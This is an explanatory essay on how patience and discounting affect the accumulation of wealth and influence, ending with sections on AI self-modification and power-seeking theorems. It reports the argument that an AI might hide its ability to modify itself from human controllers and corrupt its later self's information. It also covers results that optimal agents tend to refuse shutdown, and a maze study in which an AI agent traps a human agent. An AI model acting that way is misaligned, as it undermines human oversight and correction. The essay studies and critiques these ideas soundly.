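Patience can also bring wealth without saving. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two sides would divide a sum of money if they took turns making offers and each round of delay reduced its value to them. Suppose the patient side has a discount factor γ of 0.99 per round and the impatient side has 0.95. Let x be the share the patient side gets when it makes the offer, and y the share the impatient side gets when it does.

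If the impatient side rejects an offer, it can expect y one round later, which is worth 0.95y to it now. The patient side therefore offers exactly that much and keeps x = 1 − 0.95y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − 0.99x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84.

The patient side gets about 84 percent if it moves first and 83 percent if it moves second. The two sides agree immediately, so the patient side benefits from being willing to wait without having to wait.

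An agent's share depends on how patient it is relative to the other side. Against an opponent with a γ of 0.999, the same agent would get only about 9 percent, even if it moved first. The result assumes that both sides know each other's discount factors and that neither has a better offer elsewhere. If the other side doesn't know its discount factor, an impatient side has a reason to appear patient.

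The patient side's advantage also shrinks when talks might collapse. If each rejected offer carries a 10 percent chance that both sides get nothing, their combined discount factors fall to 0.891 and 0.855. The patient side's share when it moves first drops from 84 to 61 percent, because the risk makes both sides eager to settle.

### What slows or reverses accumulation

Habits can change which investor survives. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) extends Yan's analysis to investors who judge their consumption against a standard of living that rises as the economy grows. If η is above 1, a rising standard makes extra consumption in the future more valuable, which gives investors a reason to save. Among investors who differ only in their habits, the one with the strongest habit then survives, whereas the one with the weakest habit survives if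 η is below 1.

This effect can outweigh a difference in patience. Suppose growth is 2 percent, η is 3 for both investors, and their δs are 1 and 2 percent. Without habits, their indexes are 7 and 8 percent, and the patient investor wins because the lower index wins. A standard of strength β replaces η in the index with η − β(η − 1). If only the less patient investor has such a standard, with a β of 0.5, the η in that investor's index falls from 3 to 2. The index then falls from 8 to 6 percent, so the less patient investor wins.

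*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that selection works in general if either relative risk aversion (η) or the economy's output has an upper limit. Otherwise, investors with worse forecasts can keep a substantial share forever. The paper's investors differ only in their beliefs, but a difference in time preference (δ) would enter the central equation in the same way.

Suppose, for example, that η rises in proportion to consumption and two investors differ only in δ. The more patient investor's lead in consumption then grows by a fixed amount each year. If the economy grows by a fixed percentage each year, that lead becomes negligible relative to the economy, and each investor's share approaches one half. Kogan and colleagues call the usual assumption of a constant η a "knife-edge case" because preferences very close to it can give a different result.

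Prudent investors can also fail when markets are missing. In examples that Blume and Easley describe, over-optimistic investors push up the price of an asset so far that rational investors prefer to consume more now. That is a sensible response to the high price, but it means they save too little to survive.

All these models also assume that agents gain wealth only by saving and trading, and that nobody takes it from them. Suppose the patient saver in the two-saver example faces a 2 percent yearly risk of losing everything, perhaps because a large fortune attracts thieves or hostile governments. The chance of keeping the fortune for a century is then about 13 percent. Multiplied by the 7.4-fold gain, this gives 0.98, so on average the patient saver's wealth does not grow relative to the other saver's. A saver who knew about the danger would also spend faster. If both savers faced the same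 risk, neither would gain an advantage from it.

The same distinction applies to taxes. A 2 percent yearly tax on only the patient saver's wealth would stop that saver from pulling ahead, but taxing both savers' wealth at the same rate would leave the ratio between them growing as before. Accumulation may also fail because the people who inherit control of a fund have different aims from its founder, which is often called value drift. Trammell argued in an interview, *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), that the benefits of waiting outweigh both financial risks and changes in society's values. In the two-saver example, even a 2 percent yearly risk was enough to cancel a large difference in patience, so his conclusion probably depends on keeping that risk small.

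Death interrupts accumulation unless savers care about their heirs. Ramsey also considered people who start their working lives with nothing, save for later and spend everything before they die. A patient person becomes richer than an impatient one for a time, but leaves nothing to heirs. Each group of savers holds a constant amount of capital as its members are born and die, so no family ends up with most of the wealth.

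Actual wealth is much more concentrated than income, possibly because patience is already having this effect. Stachurski and Toda (2019), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, prove that a standard model cannot reproduce this concentration if people live forever, save without risk and have constant discount factors. Differences in patience can produce it, but so can risky investments or finite lives. A large fortune may therefore reflect luck as much as patience.

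### Full automation

In most economies, wages limit the wealth gap between patient and impatient people. A worker with no savings still has an income, and capital becomes less profitable as it accumulates because there are too few people to use it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, December 2025) argues that advanced AI and robotics could remove this limit. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers, but robots that can do all the work would remain useful as their number grew. The share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, would then approach 100 percent.

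Trammell and Patel describe inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. They put it at 0.42 for income in the United States before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They suggest that under full automation the income Gini might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no shocks to their wealth. But if some people persistently saved more, they would keep getting richer relative to everyone else. A family that spent its fortune would find it almost impossible to recover, since it could no longer rebuild its wealth by working.

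In their account, most of the wealth eventually goes to people who are already among the richest when automation arrives, are unusually patient or "act that way by saving a lot", and take the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth. These people also need to bind themselves and their heirs to this behaviour, for instance through family trusts. American foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets each year, but this would do little to stop them from growing if capital earned many times that.

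When returns are high, η can matter more than patience in deciding who ends up with most of the wealth. An economy in which robots can multiply without limit resembles Dasgupta's, where capital always earns the same return and each saver's wealth grows at (r − δ)/η. If a patient saver has a δ of 0.1 percent and an η of 2, and a less patient one has a δ of 3 percent and an η of 1, then at a return of 4 percent the patient saver's wealth grows by about 2 percent a year and the other's by 1 percent. At a return of 30 percent, the patient saver's wealth grows by about 15 percent a year and the other's by about 27 percent. The less patient saver could then go from 1 percent of their combined wealth to half in about 38 years. Very high returns also speed up concentration, because they widen the gap between the two growth rates.

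Trammell and Patel think that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances, which should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital because people tend to care less about their heirs' consumption than about their own. A minimum spending rate for individuals would also prevent the most determined savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. But capital is hard to tax because owners can move it abroad by directing new investment there. An investor with equal holdings in two countries could make one holding twice as large as the other in around a decade at an interest rate of 5 percent, or within a year at 100 percent.

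Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines the essay's claims that workers' share of income will fall to zero and that a global capital tax would then be essentially the only remedy. The argument about saving depends on the first claim. If people continued to value some work that machines could not replace, impatient families would still earn wages and could rebuild their savings.

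A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that AI systems may come to own most of the capital. Rapid technological change would create new kinds of capital, and AI systems would probably understand their value sooner than human investors. Today's wealthy families could then lose their share even if they saved almost everything.

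## How does hyperbolic discounting change an agent's plans?

A hyperbolic discounter's plans can change as time passes even when nothing unexpected happens, whereas an exponential discounter can keep to one savings plan for centuries.

A common hyperbolic curve multiplies the value of a reward after a delay D by 1/(1 + kD), where a larger k means steeper discounting. If k is 0.2 per day, waiting one more day takes 17 percent off the value of a reward due today, but only 3 percent off one due in 30 days. An exponential discounter with a γ of 0.937 per day also values a reward 30 days away at about one seventh of its immediate value, but it gives more weight than the hyperbolic discounter to earlier rewards and less to later ones.

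### Preference reversal

Suppose the hyperbolic discounter can have 100 units today or 110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's 110 is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7 today, so it takes the 100. If the choice is between 100 in 30 days and 110 in 31 days, the values are 14.3 and 15.3, so it prefers to wait for the 110. Thirty days later it faces the first choice again and takes the 100. The switch comes five days before the earlier payment, when both options are worth 50. An exponential discounter never switches, because its ranking of the two payments is the same however far away they are.

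Economists call this switch a preference reversal, and they call preferences that lead to it time-inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite research in which many people chose between $100 and $110 this way. But the evidence that people change their minds is weaker than it looks. Every experiment that Halevy (2005) knew of when writing *Diminishing Impatience* took place at a single point in time, so the researchers had inferred the later reversal without observing it.

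### The changing planner

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out how such preferences affect a long plan. For example, suppose a person with logarithmic utility has 110 units to spend over three years and puts weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on the current year and the next two. The best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights, which gives 60, 30 and 20. A year later 50 units remain, but the second year now has a weight of 1 and the third a weight of 1/2. The planner therefore spends about 33 units instead of 30 and leaves about 17 instead of 20 for the last year, despite having learned nothing new.

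An agent's plans can change when it measures delay from the present, because the present keeps moving. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. The date's weight stays the same as it approaches if it matters because it is the drinker's birthday, but rises if it was discounted only for being far off. Strotz proved that when discounting depends only on distance from the present, people will still want to follow their earlier plans only if they discount exponentially.

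What the agent does next depends on whether it foresees the reversal in its preferences. A sophisticated agent does, while a naive one expects its later self to share its present preferences. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, compare the two using a simpler discount curve, which multiplies everything after the present step by an extra factor b.

Suppose b is 0.8, there is no other discounting, and building a network of allies costs 5 units in the month the agent does it. The network then brings 1 unit a month until a fixed date ten years away. Building it now is worth −5 + 0.8 × 120 = 91, and building it next month is worth 0.8 × (119 − 5) = 91.2, so the naive agent decides to wait. Next month it makes the same comparison and puts the work off again, so it never gains the 115 units the network would have brought after costs. In this example, the agent will indefinitely postpone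 any project that costs more than four months' benefit, however long the benefit would last.

A sophisticated agent would also like to wait a month, but it knows that its later self may want to wait too. A two-month delay is worth only 90.4, less than starting now, so the agent starts at once if it expects its later self to delay. The network is therefore at most a month late.

Ambition can make a naive agent procrastinate more. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) covers agents that choose among several projects. Suppose the agent could also build a smaller network that takes 2 units to build and brings 0.6 a month. If that were the only option, it would start immediately. When it can build either network, it intends to build the larger one next month and ends up with neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that making such an agent more patient about the long run can increase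 procrastination, because its plans become more ambitious. This requires a bias towards the present, some naivety and a choice of projects. Under those conditions, an agent may gather less influence as it becomes more patient.

Foresight helps less when the agent accumulates by leaving something alone. Imagine a fund worth 100 today and 140, 190 and 260 in the next three years, which the agent can cash in only once, and let b be 0.7. When the fund reaches 190, the agent will take the money, because 260 a year later is worth only 182 to it. The naive agent doesn't foresee this, so it plans to wait for 260 and ends up with 190. The sophisticated agent works backwards. It knows it would take 190, so it would take 140 the year before, because 0.7 × 190 is only 133. It therefore takes 100 today, because 0.7 × 140 is only 98. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this kind of backward reasoning can lead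 a sophisticated agent to large losses even when its bias is very small.

### Binding a later self

The sophisticated agent would do much better if it could lock the fund so that its later selves could not open it. Waiting for 260 is worth 182 to it today, while cashing in is worth 100, so it would pay up to 82 units for such a lock. Strotz called this precommitment. His examples were Christmas savings clubs, insurance policies with poor returns, and his own decision to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine. People who cannot bind themselves can still look for the best plan among those they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning.

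Only an agent that distrusts its later self would use a commitment device, so O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the use of these devices as evidence of sophistication. Demand for them may be low. Halevy cites an experiment by Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji that found little interest in them, as one would expect if most people were either naive or time-consistent.

Unlike a consistent agent, a sophisticated agent has a reason to secure control in order to bind its later self. It needs something that its later self cannot overrule, such as a trustee, an enforceable contract or tamper-proof hardware. But these commitments work by removing options, so the agent gains control over one outcome by giving up some of its ability to pursue other goals. Strotz thought precommitment was uncommon because people are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will make sacrifices to keep their options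 open.

Hyperbolic discounting can also either speed up or delay investment. Wei and Wei (2024), in *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting*, model a firm that can expand its capacity but never reduce it. They find that the firm expands earlier if its impatience falls faster with delay. An earlier model by Ebert and colleagues gave the opposite result, but in that model investing meant taking an immediate benefit and giving up an uncertain future. Wei and Wei reconcile the results by noting that the agent takes more risk in both cases. Ordinary patience may also contribute to the earlier expansion, because a discount curve that starts at the same rate and flattens faster gives more weight to all later profits.

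### The weight of the far future

An agent that is impatient today may still care a lot about the distant future. The table shows the total weight that each of the two discounters from the start of this section gives to all the days in a period.

| Period | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 a day | Exponential, γ = 0.937 a day |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| First year | 22.0 | 15.9 |
| First 10 years | 33.5 | 15.9 |
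| First 100 years | 45.0 | 15.9 |
| First 1,000 years | 56.5 | 15.9 |

The exponential total never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), but the hyperbolic total grows by about 11.5 each time the period becomes ten times as long, so it is infinite over an endless future. A steady income that lasts forever would then have infinite value, and the agent could not rank two such incomes by their totals. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this by allowing hyperbolic weights only where expected rewards shrink fast enough. Raising 1 + kD to a power slightly above 1 also makes the total finite.

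This difference affects how willing an agent is to invest in gaining influence. Suppose both agents earn 1 unit a day, and either can go a year without income in order to earn more permanently. The exponential discounter would do so only if its income would then rise about 20 billion-fold. The hyperbolic discounter would start today if its income would then double, provided that the alternative was never to do it and the agent expected to survive at least 83 years.

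However, the agent would rather start the project tomorrow. By waiting a day, it gains 1 unit now and loses 2 units a year from now, which are worth only 0.03 to it today. It would most like to start in 360 days, which is worthwhile even if the agent expects to last only five years. The next day, its preferred starting date is a day later. If the agent is naive, it always intends to double its income and never begins. This cannot happen to an exponential discounter, which would rather start now than tomorrow whenever the project is worth doing.

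### Which discount functions are consistent?

Lattimore and Hutter extend Strotz's result to agents whose discounting changes with age. They prove that such an agent keeps its plans in every environment only if its weights on the remaining dates are always its original weights multiplied by a common positive factor. This rescaling doesn't affect how the agent ranks plans, but any other change to the weights would reverse some choice.

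If an agent's weights on future rewards depend only on delay, its plans stay consistent over time only if it discounts exponentially. If the weights are tied to fixed dates, they can follow any curve without making the plans inconsistent. For example, an agent that cares equally about every year until 2050 and not at all about later years is consistent, but one that always cares about only the present step and the next is not.

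In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can claim a prize of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. An exponential discounter with a γ of 0.9 waits two steps and takes 3/4. The agent with the two-step window always prefers the next prize to the present one, so it waits forever and gets nothing. If the prize stands for influence, this agent keeps accumulating it and never uses it, even though it never looks more than one step ahead. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the loss is small if the weights change only slightly from one step to the next, so rounding errors in an exponential curve do little harm.

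### Hyperbolic choices from an unknown hazard

Some agents that seem to discount hyperbolically have consistent plans. A constant, known risk of loss, or hazard, has the same effect as exponential discounting. In 1998 Peter Sozou considered an agent facing a constant hazard of unknown size. Such an agent should average the exponential curves for all the possible hazards, weighting each by its probability. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that the average is exactly 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay, if the probability of a hazard falls off exponentially with its size and the mean hazard is k. The curve flattens because a reward can survive a long delay only if the hazard is low.

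With a mean hazard of 0.2 a day, this agent prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow but 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, like the hyperbolic discounter. If both promises are still good after 30 days, it infers that the hazard is probably low and reduces its estimate to about 0.03 a day. The 110 due the next day is then worth 106.9, so it waits as planned.

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, conclude that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a preference reversal, because waiting makes the agent more patient. They complain that the term "hyperbolic discounting" is used both for a difference between choices made at the same time about near and distant rewards and for a change of mind about a single choice as time passes. Halevy proves more generally that an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, and whose pure time preference depends only on delay, keeps its plans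 if and only if that preference is exponential, whatever form the danger takes.

Real reversals need another explanation, and Dasgupta and Maskin offer one based on rewards that may arrive early. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush whose fruit is richer but usually ripens later. Either crop might ripen early, but the chance of this shrinks as the days pass. That lowers the expected value of waiting more at the blackberry bush, because its fruit is richer. Eventually the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. An urge to switch that evolved in such conditions would mislead an animal only when the timing of rewards was unusual.

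Disagreement about the right discount rate can also produce a falling rate. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) used a survey of 2,160 economists to show that society's effective rate declines over time even if every economist believes in a constant one. If half of them favour 1 percent a year and half favour 5 percent, averaging their discount curves gives a rate that starts at 3 percent and falls to about 1.1 percent after a century, because those who favour 5 percent give almost no weight to anything that remote.

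Halevy notes that this version, unlike Sozou's, leads to inconsistent choices. In Sozou's version, a reward's survival for a century is evidence that the hazard is low, whereas here the passing of time is no evidence that the discount rate is low. A committee with the same split of opinion meeting in a hundred years would go back to 3 percent and overturn the plan.

### Would a rational AI replace its hyperbolic curve?

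In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue that an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, could be rational and still disagree with its later self. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without contradiction and acts on that ranking. This definition does not require the agent's ranking on Monday to match its ranking on Tuesday, any more than it requires two people to agree.

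Miller and Yampolskiy also think that preferences which emerged unpredictably from an AI's code would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most discount functions are. This is less convincing, because an AI's discount function is not drawn at random during development, and under Lattimore and Hutter's theorem any discount schedule tied to fixed dates is consistent, including one with no discounting at all. An AI seems more likely to become inconsistent by copying human preferences, which Miller and Yampolskiy also mention.

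The usual reply is that an AI able to modify itself would remove the inconsistency, because its later choices will be mistakes by its present standards. Miller and Yampolskiy agree that it would have this motive, but argue that it would keep its current hyperbola and tie it to the date of the change, rather than switch to an exponential curve that misrepresents its current trade-offs. If the original weight on a reward t steps ahead is 1/(1 + t), the new weight is 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of steps since the change. In *a hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski likewise suggests that an agent with perfect control over its own preferences would fix its hyperbola to a specific point in time.

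An agent that modified itself in this way would grow more patient with age. With a k of 0.2 a day, its discount rate would be about 10 percent a year after a decade and 1 percent after a century. After a thousand years it would reach 0.1 percent, the rate Stern chose for the British government. Sozou's agent would discount at the same rates after surviving for as long. The agent that always meant to start gathering in 360 days would now start on the date it had set.

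Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AI might not change its preferences, at least at first. Its creators may have blocked such changes, or it may dislike changing itself. It might also postpone the change so that, while humans still control it, they don't learn that it can modify itself. If it were racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, spending even a few nanoseconds on the change would put some of them permanently out of reach.

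Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI might also bind its later self by reducing that self's intelligence and resources or corrupting its information, so that following the old plan would be safer than making a new one. The AI would then give up future influence to protect its present goals. But it would first need to foresee its own reversals, since a naive AI would expect to keep its plans and see no reason to bind itself.

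## What do theorems about reinforcement learning say about the discount factor?

How much an agent values influence depends on its goals, and people may not know an AI system's goals in advance. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) therefore asked what an agent would do under most of the goals it could have. They treated the discount factor γ as a variable, so their theorems also bear on whether patient agents are more inclined to seek influence than impatient ones.

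### States, rewards and POWER

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This is a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In chess, for example, a state is a position on the board and an action is a move. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number each time it is in the state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

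The same environment can go with many reward functions. Engineers could reward a warehouse robot for stacking boxes, for unstacking them or for parking by the door. Turner and colleagues measure influence by how well an agent could do on average across such goals. Their measure is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average runs over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average reward per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

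Turner and colleagues illustrate this by comparing three places in a small environment. The first is a dead end, which the agent can never leave. The second is a pair of rooms, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. The third is a room with an alcove. The agent can stay in the room indefinitely but must leave the alcove after one step. Suppose each state has a random reward, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

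In the dead end, the agent gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so the POWER is 1/2. In the pair of rooms, it goes to the better one and stays there. The better of two random rewards averages 2/3, so the POWER is 2/3. In the room with an alcove, the agent visits the alcove on every other step if the reward there is higher. It therefore gets the better of the two rewards on odd steps but only the room's own reward on even steps. The even steps carry γ times as much weight as the odd ones, so the POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

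| Place | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Room with an alcove | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Pair of rooms | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At a γ of 0, only the next step counts, so a brief visit is as good as a permanent stay and the alcove is worth as much as a second room. Lasting options gain an advantage only as the agent looks further ahead. Not every gap grows with γ, though. The pair of rooms beats the dead end by the same amount at every γ, and the lead of the room with an alcove over the dead end halves as γ goes from 0 to 1.

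POWER is an average per step, so it doesn't measure how large an advantage is over the agent's whole future. The pair of rooms always has 1/6 more POWER than the dead end, but its total advantage is γ/(1 − γ) times as large, which is 1/6 of a unit of reward at a γ of 0.5, 1.5 units at 0.9 and 16.5 units at 0.99. On average across goals, then, a more patient agent would give up more reward now to keep the same options. Elliott Thornley's theorems on shutdown examine this kind of trade-off.

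### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way. They say that one action is at least as good as another for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first as favour the second. The theorems therefore do not require rewards to be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

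Suppose an agent can enter a shutdown state or one of two rooms, and then stays there for good. If the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six, so staying active is better in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, shutdown would be best in 1 percent of the assignments.

The proofs rely on swapping rewards. If every state the agent can reach by going left has a matching state it can reach by going right, then swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Reward functions that favour left therefore cannot outnumber those that favour right. If going right also leads to states with no match on the left, more reward functions can favour right than left.

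### Results for every γ, and results for γ = 1

One group of results holds at every γ from 0 to 1. If the futures that follow one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures that follow another, then for most reward functions the first action is at least as good and leads to at least as much POWER. For example, going right in the small environment leads to the pair of rooms, and going left leads to the room with an alcove. The agent can do anything on the right that it can do on the left, so most reward functions favour going right. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot would similarly tend to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it removes options.

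This holds at a γ of 0.1 as well as at 0.999, so it gives no reason to think that patient agents are keener to preserve their options. The condition is also strict, because the copied futures must match step by step. It does not cover shutdown in the small environment, where the agent can enter the dead end at once and stay there, but can reach the pair of rooms only through an entrance where it cannot stay. So no future on the right matches the dead end exactly.

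The results about shutdown need much less symmetry, but they apply only when γ is 1. Such an agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the states it keeps visiting for ever matter to it. Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions it tends to end up in the larger of two sets of such states, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. They usually model shutdown as a single state with no exit, which makes it a very small set. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player caught by a ghost is stuck in one "game over" state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of lasting patterns of play. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

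POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER when γ is 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the environment. Turner and colleagues leave proving a similar result about which action is optimal to future work, and a simple example suggests why this is harder.

Suppose that each state gives a reward of 1 with 90 percent probability and 0 otherwise. The agent can enter shutdown now or walk along a corridor of 100 states to a hall with many rooms. When γ is 1, the corridor does not matter, and surviving is almost never worse than shutdown. When γ is between 0 and 1, shutdown is better in about 90 percent of cases. In those cases, the shutdown state gives a reward of 1 forever, which this model allows, while the corridor almost certainly contains at least one state with a reward of 0.

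When γ is close to 1, the corridor still leads to more POWER than shutdown, which shows that gaining POWER and acting optimally can require different actions. In another example, from Turner and colleagues, one route keeps three final states within reach and has a POWER of 3/4, while another keeps only two of them and has a POWER of 2/3. The route with less POWER is still optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because when the best final state is one of those two, the route with more POWER takes longer to reach it.

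Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents. People often cite this claim, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

It would also be difficult to derive the conjecture from POWER alone. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that when γ is 1, an agent cannot expect any action to increase its POWER, because it loses nothing by waiting. If it is poor now but could certainly become rich in a thousand steps, it already has as much POWER as if it were rich. So at the value of γ where the shutdown results apply, an agent cannot expect to gain POWER by gathering resources.

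### Does POWER-seeking rise steadily with γ?

Patience matters when options are far away. Turner's thesis shows that if an agent must pass through a fixed sequence of states before it has any choice, each step multiplies the advantage of that choice by γ. Suppose a hall gives access to 99 rooms where the agent can stay, and rewards are again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The hall has a POWER of 0.99, and a state k steps before it has a POWER of 0.5 + 0.49 × γ^k.

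| Steps to the hall | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.671 | 0.943 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.943 |

Suppose the agent can enter a shutdown state instead of setting off for the hall. With rewards of this kind, the figures in the table are also the proportion of reward functions for which it refuses shutdown. If the hall is 100 steps away, an agent with a γ of 0.9 refuses for about half of the reward functions, while one with a γ of 0.999 refuses for 94 percent. Here the tendency to avoid shutdown does rise steadily with patience.

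In other environments, which action leads to more POWER depends on how patient the agent is. In one example from Turner's thesis, moving down leads to more POWER than moving up when γ is near 0, and the reverse is true when γ is near 1. Turner suggests that short-sighted agents might tend to accumulate short-term POWER and far-sighted agents long-term POWER.

The discount factor can determine which of two training courses gives an agent more POWER. The first course offers a choice of three short placements, after which everyone gets the same permanent job. The second offers a choice between two permanent jobs. If each placement lasts one step, the first course has a POWER of 0.75 − 0.25γ and the second has a POWER of 2/3, so the first gives more POWER only when γ is below 1/3. An agent seeking POWER would therefore choose the first course if its γ were 0.1 and the second if its γ were 0.9.

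Turner also proves that in any finite environment, the ranking of states by POWER stops changing once γ is high enough. In the example of the courses, the ranking stops changing at γ = 1/3.

Raising the discount factor γ makes an agent give more weight to distant or lasting options relative to nearby ones, so the theorems do not show that power-seeking rises steadily with γ. If the kind of influence that worries people takes a long time to acquire, patient agents have more reason to pursue it. Whether it does take a long time depends on the environment, and the theorems do not establish this.

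### Two agents in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) computed POWER at different horizons in a 31-cell maze. For a single agent with a γ of 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, which offered the most immediate options. At longer horizons, POWER was concentrated in fewer places, mostly near the centre.

Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents in the maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learned a policy for each of many reward functions. They held these policies fixed while the AI agent learned the best response to each, because they expected a powerful AI to learn much faster than people do. The two agents' rewards were unrelated, so neither had a built-in reason to help or hinder the other.

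The two agents' POWER was compared for every pair of positions. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| Rule | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| The agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases, even though the agents' goals were unrelated. When the agents could share a cell, the conflict was weaker between far-sighted agents than between short-sighted ones. When they could not, the conflict was equally strong for both, but for different reasons. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER by standing next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted AI agent had the most POWER when it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor.

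As Harris and simonsdsuo raised γ, signs of this trapping option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9, although they did not publish the data for the values in between. A γ of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of ten steps, so the agent probably has to look about that far ahead before blocking a corridor seems worthwhile. If so, a small increase in patience can make a harmful option attractive. But the evidence is from a single small maze, and the correlations measure how much the agents value positions, not how often one agent traps the other.

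### How much can counting predict?

Counting shuffled reward functions helps to predict behaviour only if the shuffled versions are reasonably likely to occur. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that gives its highest reward to shutdown. Most shuffles of its rewards favour survival, but the agent acts on its own rewards and shuts down. Thorstad compares it with a person who could either help an old lady across the street or rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to the options, most shuffles of the person's values would favour a crime, but the person would be no more likely to commit one.

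*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier paper by the same philosopher, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Designers choose rewards with some care, so what would happen if they used no judgement is not a good guide to what will happen. Turner and colleagues accept that some shuffles are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

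Thorstad's 2026 paper also shows that the counting argument depends heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. A sophisticated agent would more likely recognise that these states are much the same and value them similarly. The number of states is then a poor guide to what an agent will do, so the fact that shutdown is only one state is little evidence that agents will avoid it.

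Tarsney partly avoids this problem by asking which outcomes an agent can bring about, and with what probabilities. In this model, an agent makes a finite series of choices and cares only about the final outcome. Suppose one choice lets it do everything that another does, and also lets it shift the probabilities a little further in every direction, as extra money might. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then take the choice that gives it more power, so this case doesn't require counting shuffled goals.

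Real choices rarely have this form, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney uses such a case to prove that some options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the rest equally likely. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers to rule out the tenth, which guarantees a good result instead of a 92 percent chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent.

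Tarsney's model supports the idea that power is useful for most goals. It has no discount factor, so it gives no reason to expect patient agents to seek power more than impatient ones.

### Optimal agents and trained agents

The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and most real tasks involve hidden information. Thorstad (2024) also raises the "wise fool problem", that people who predict catastrophe assume an agent clever enough to defeat humanity, but model its motives with simple forms of reinforcement learning that do not capture even human thought. The theorems do not cover how training gives a system its goals, which may differ from the reward used in training.

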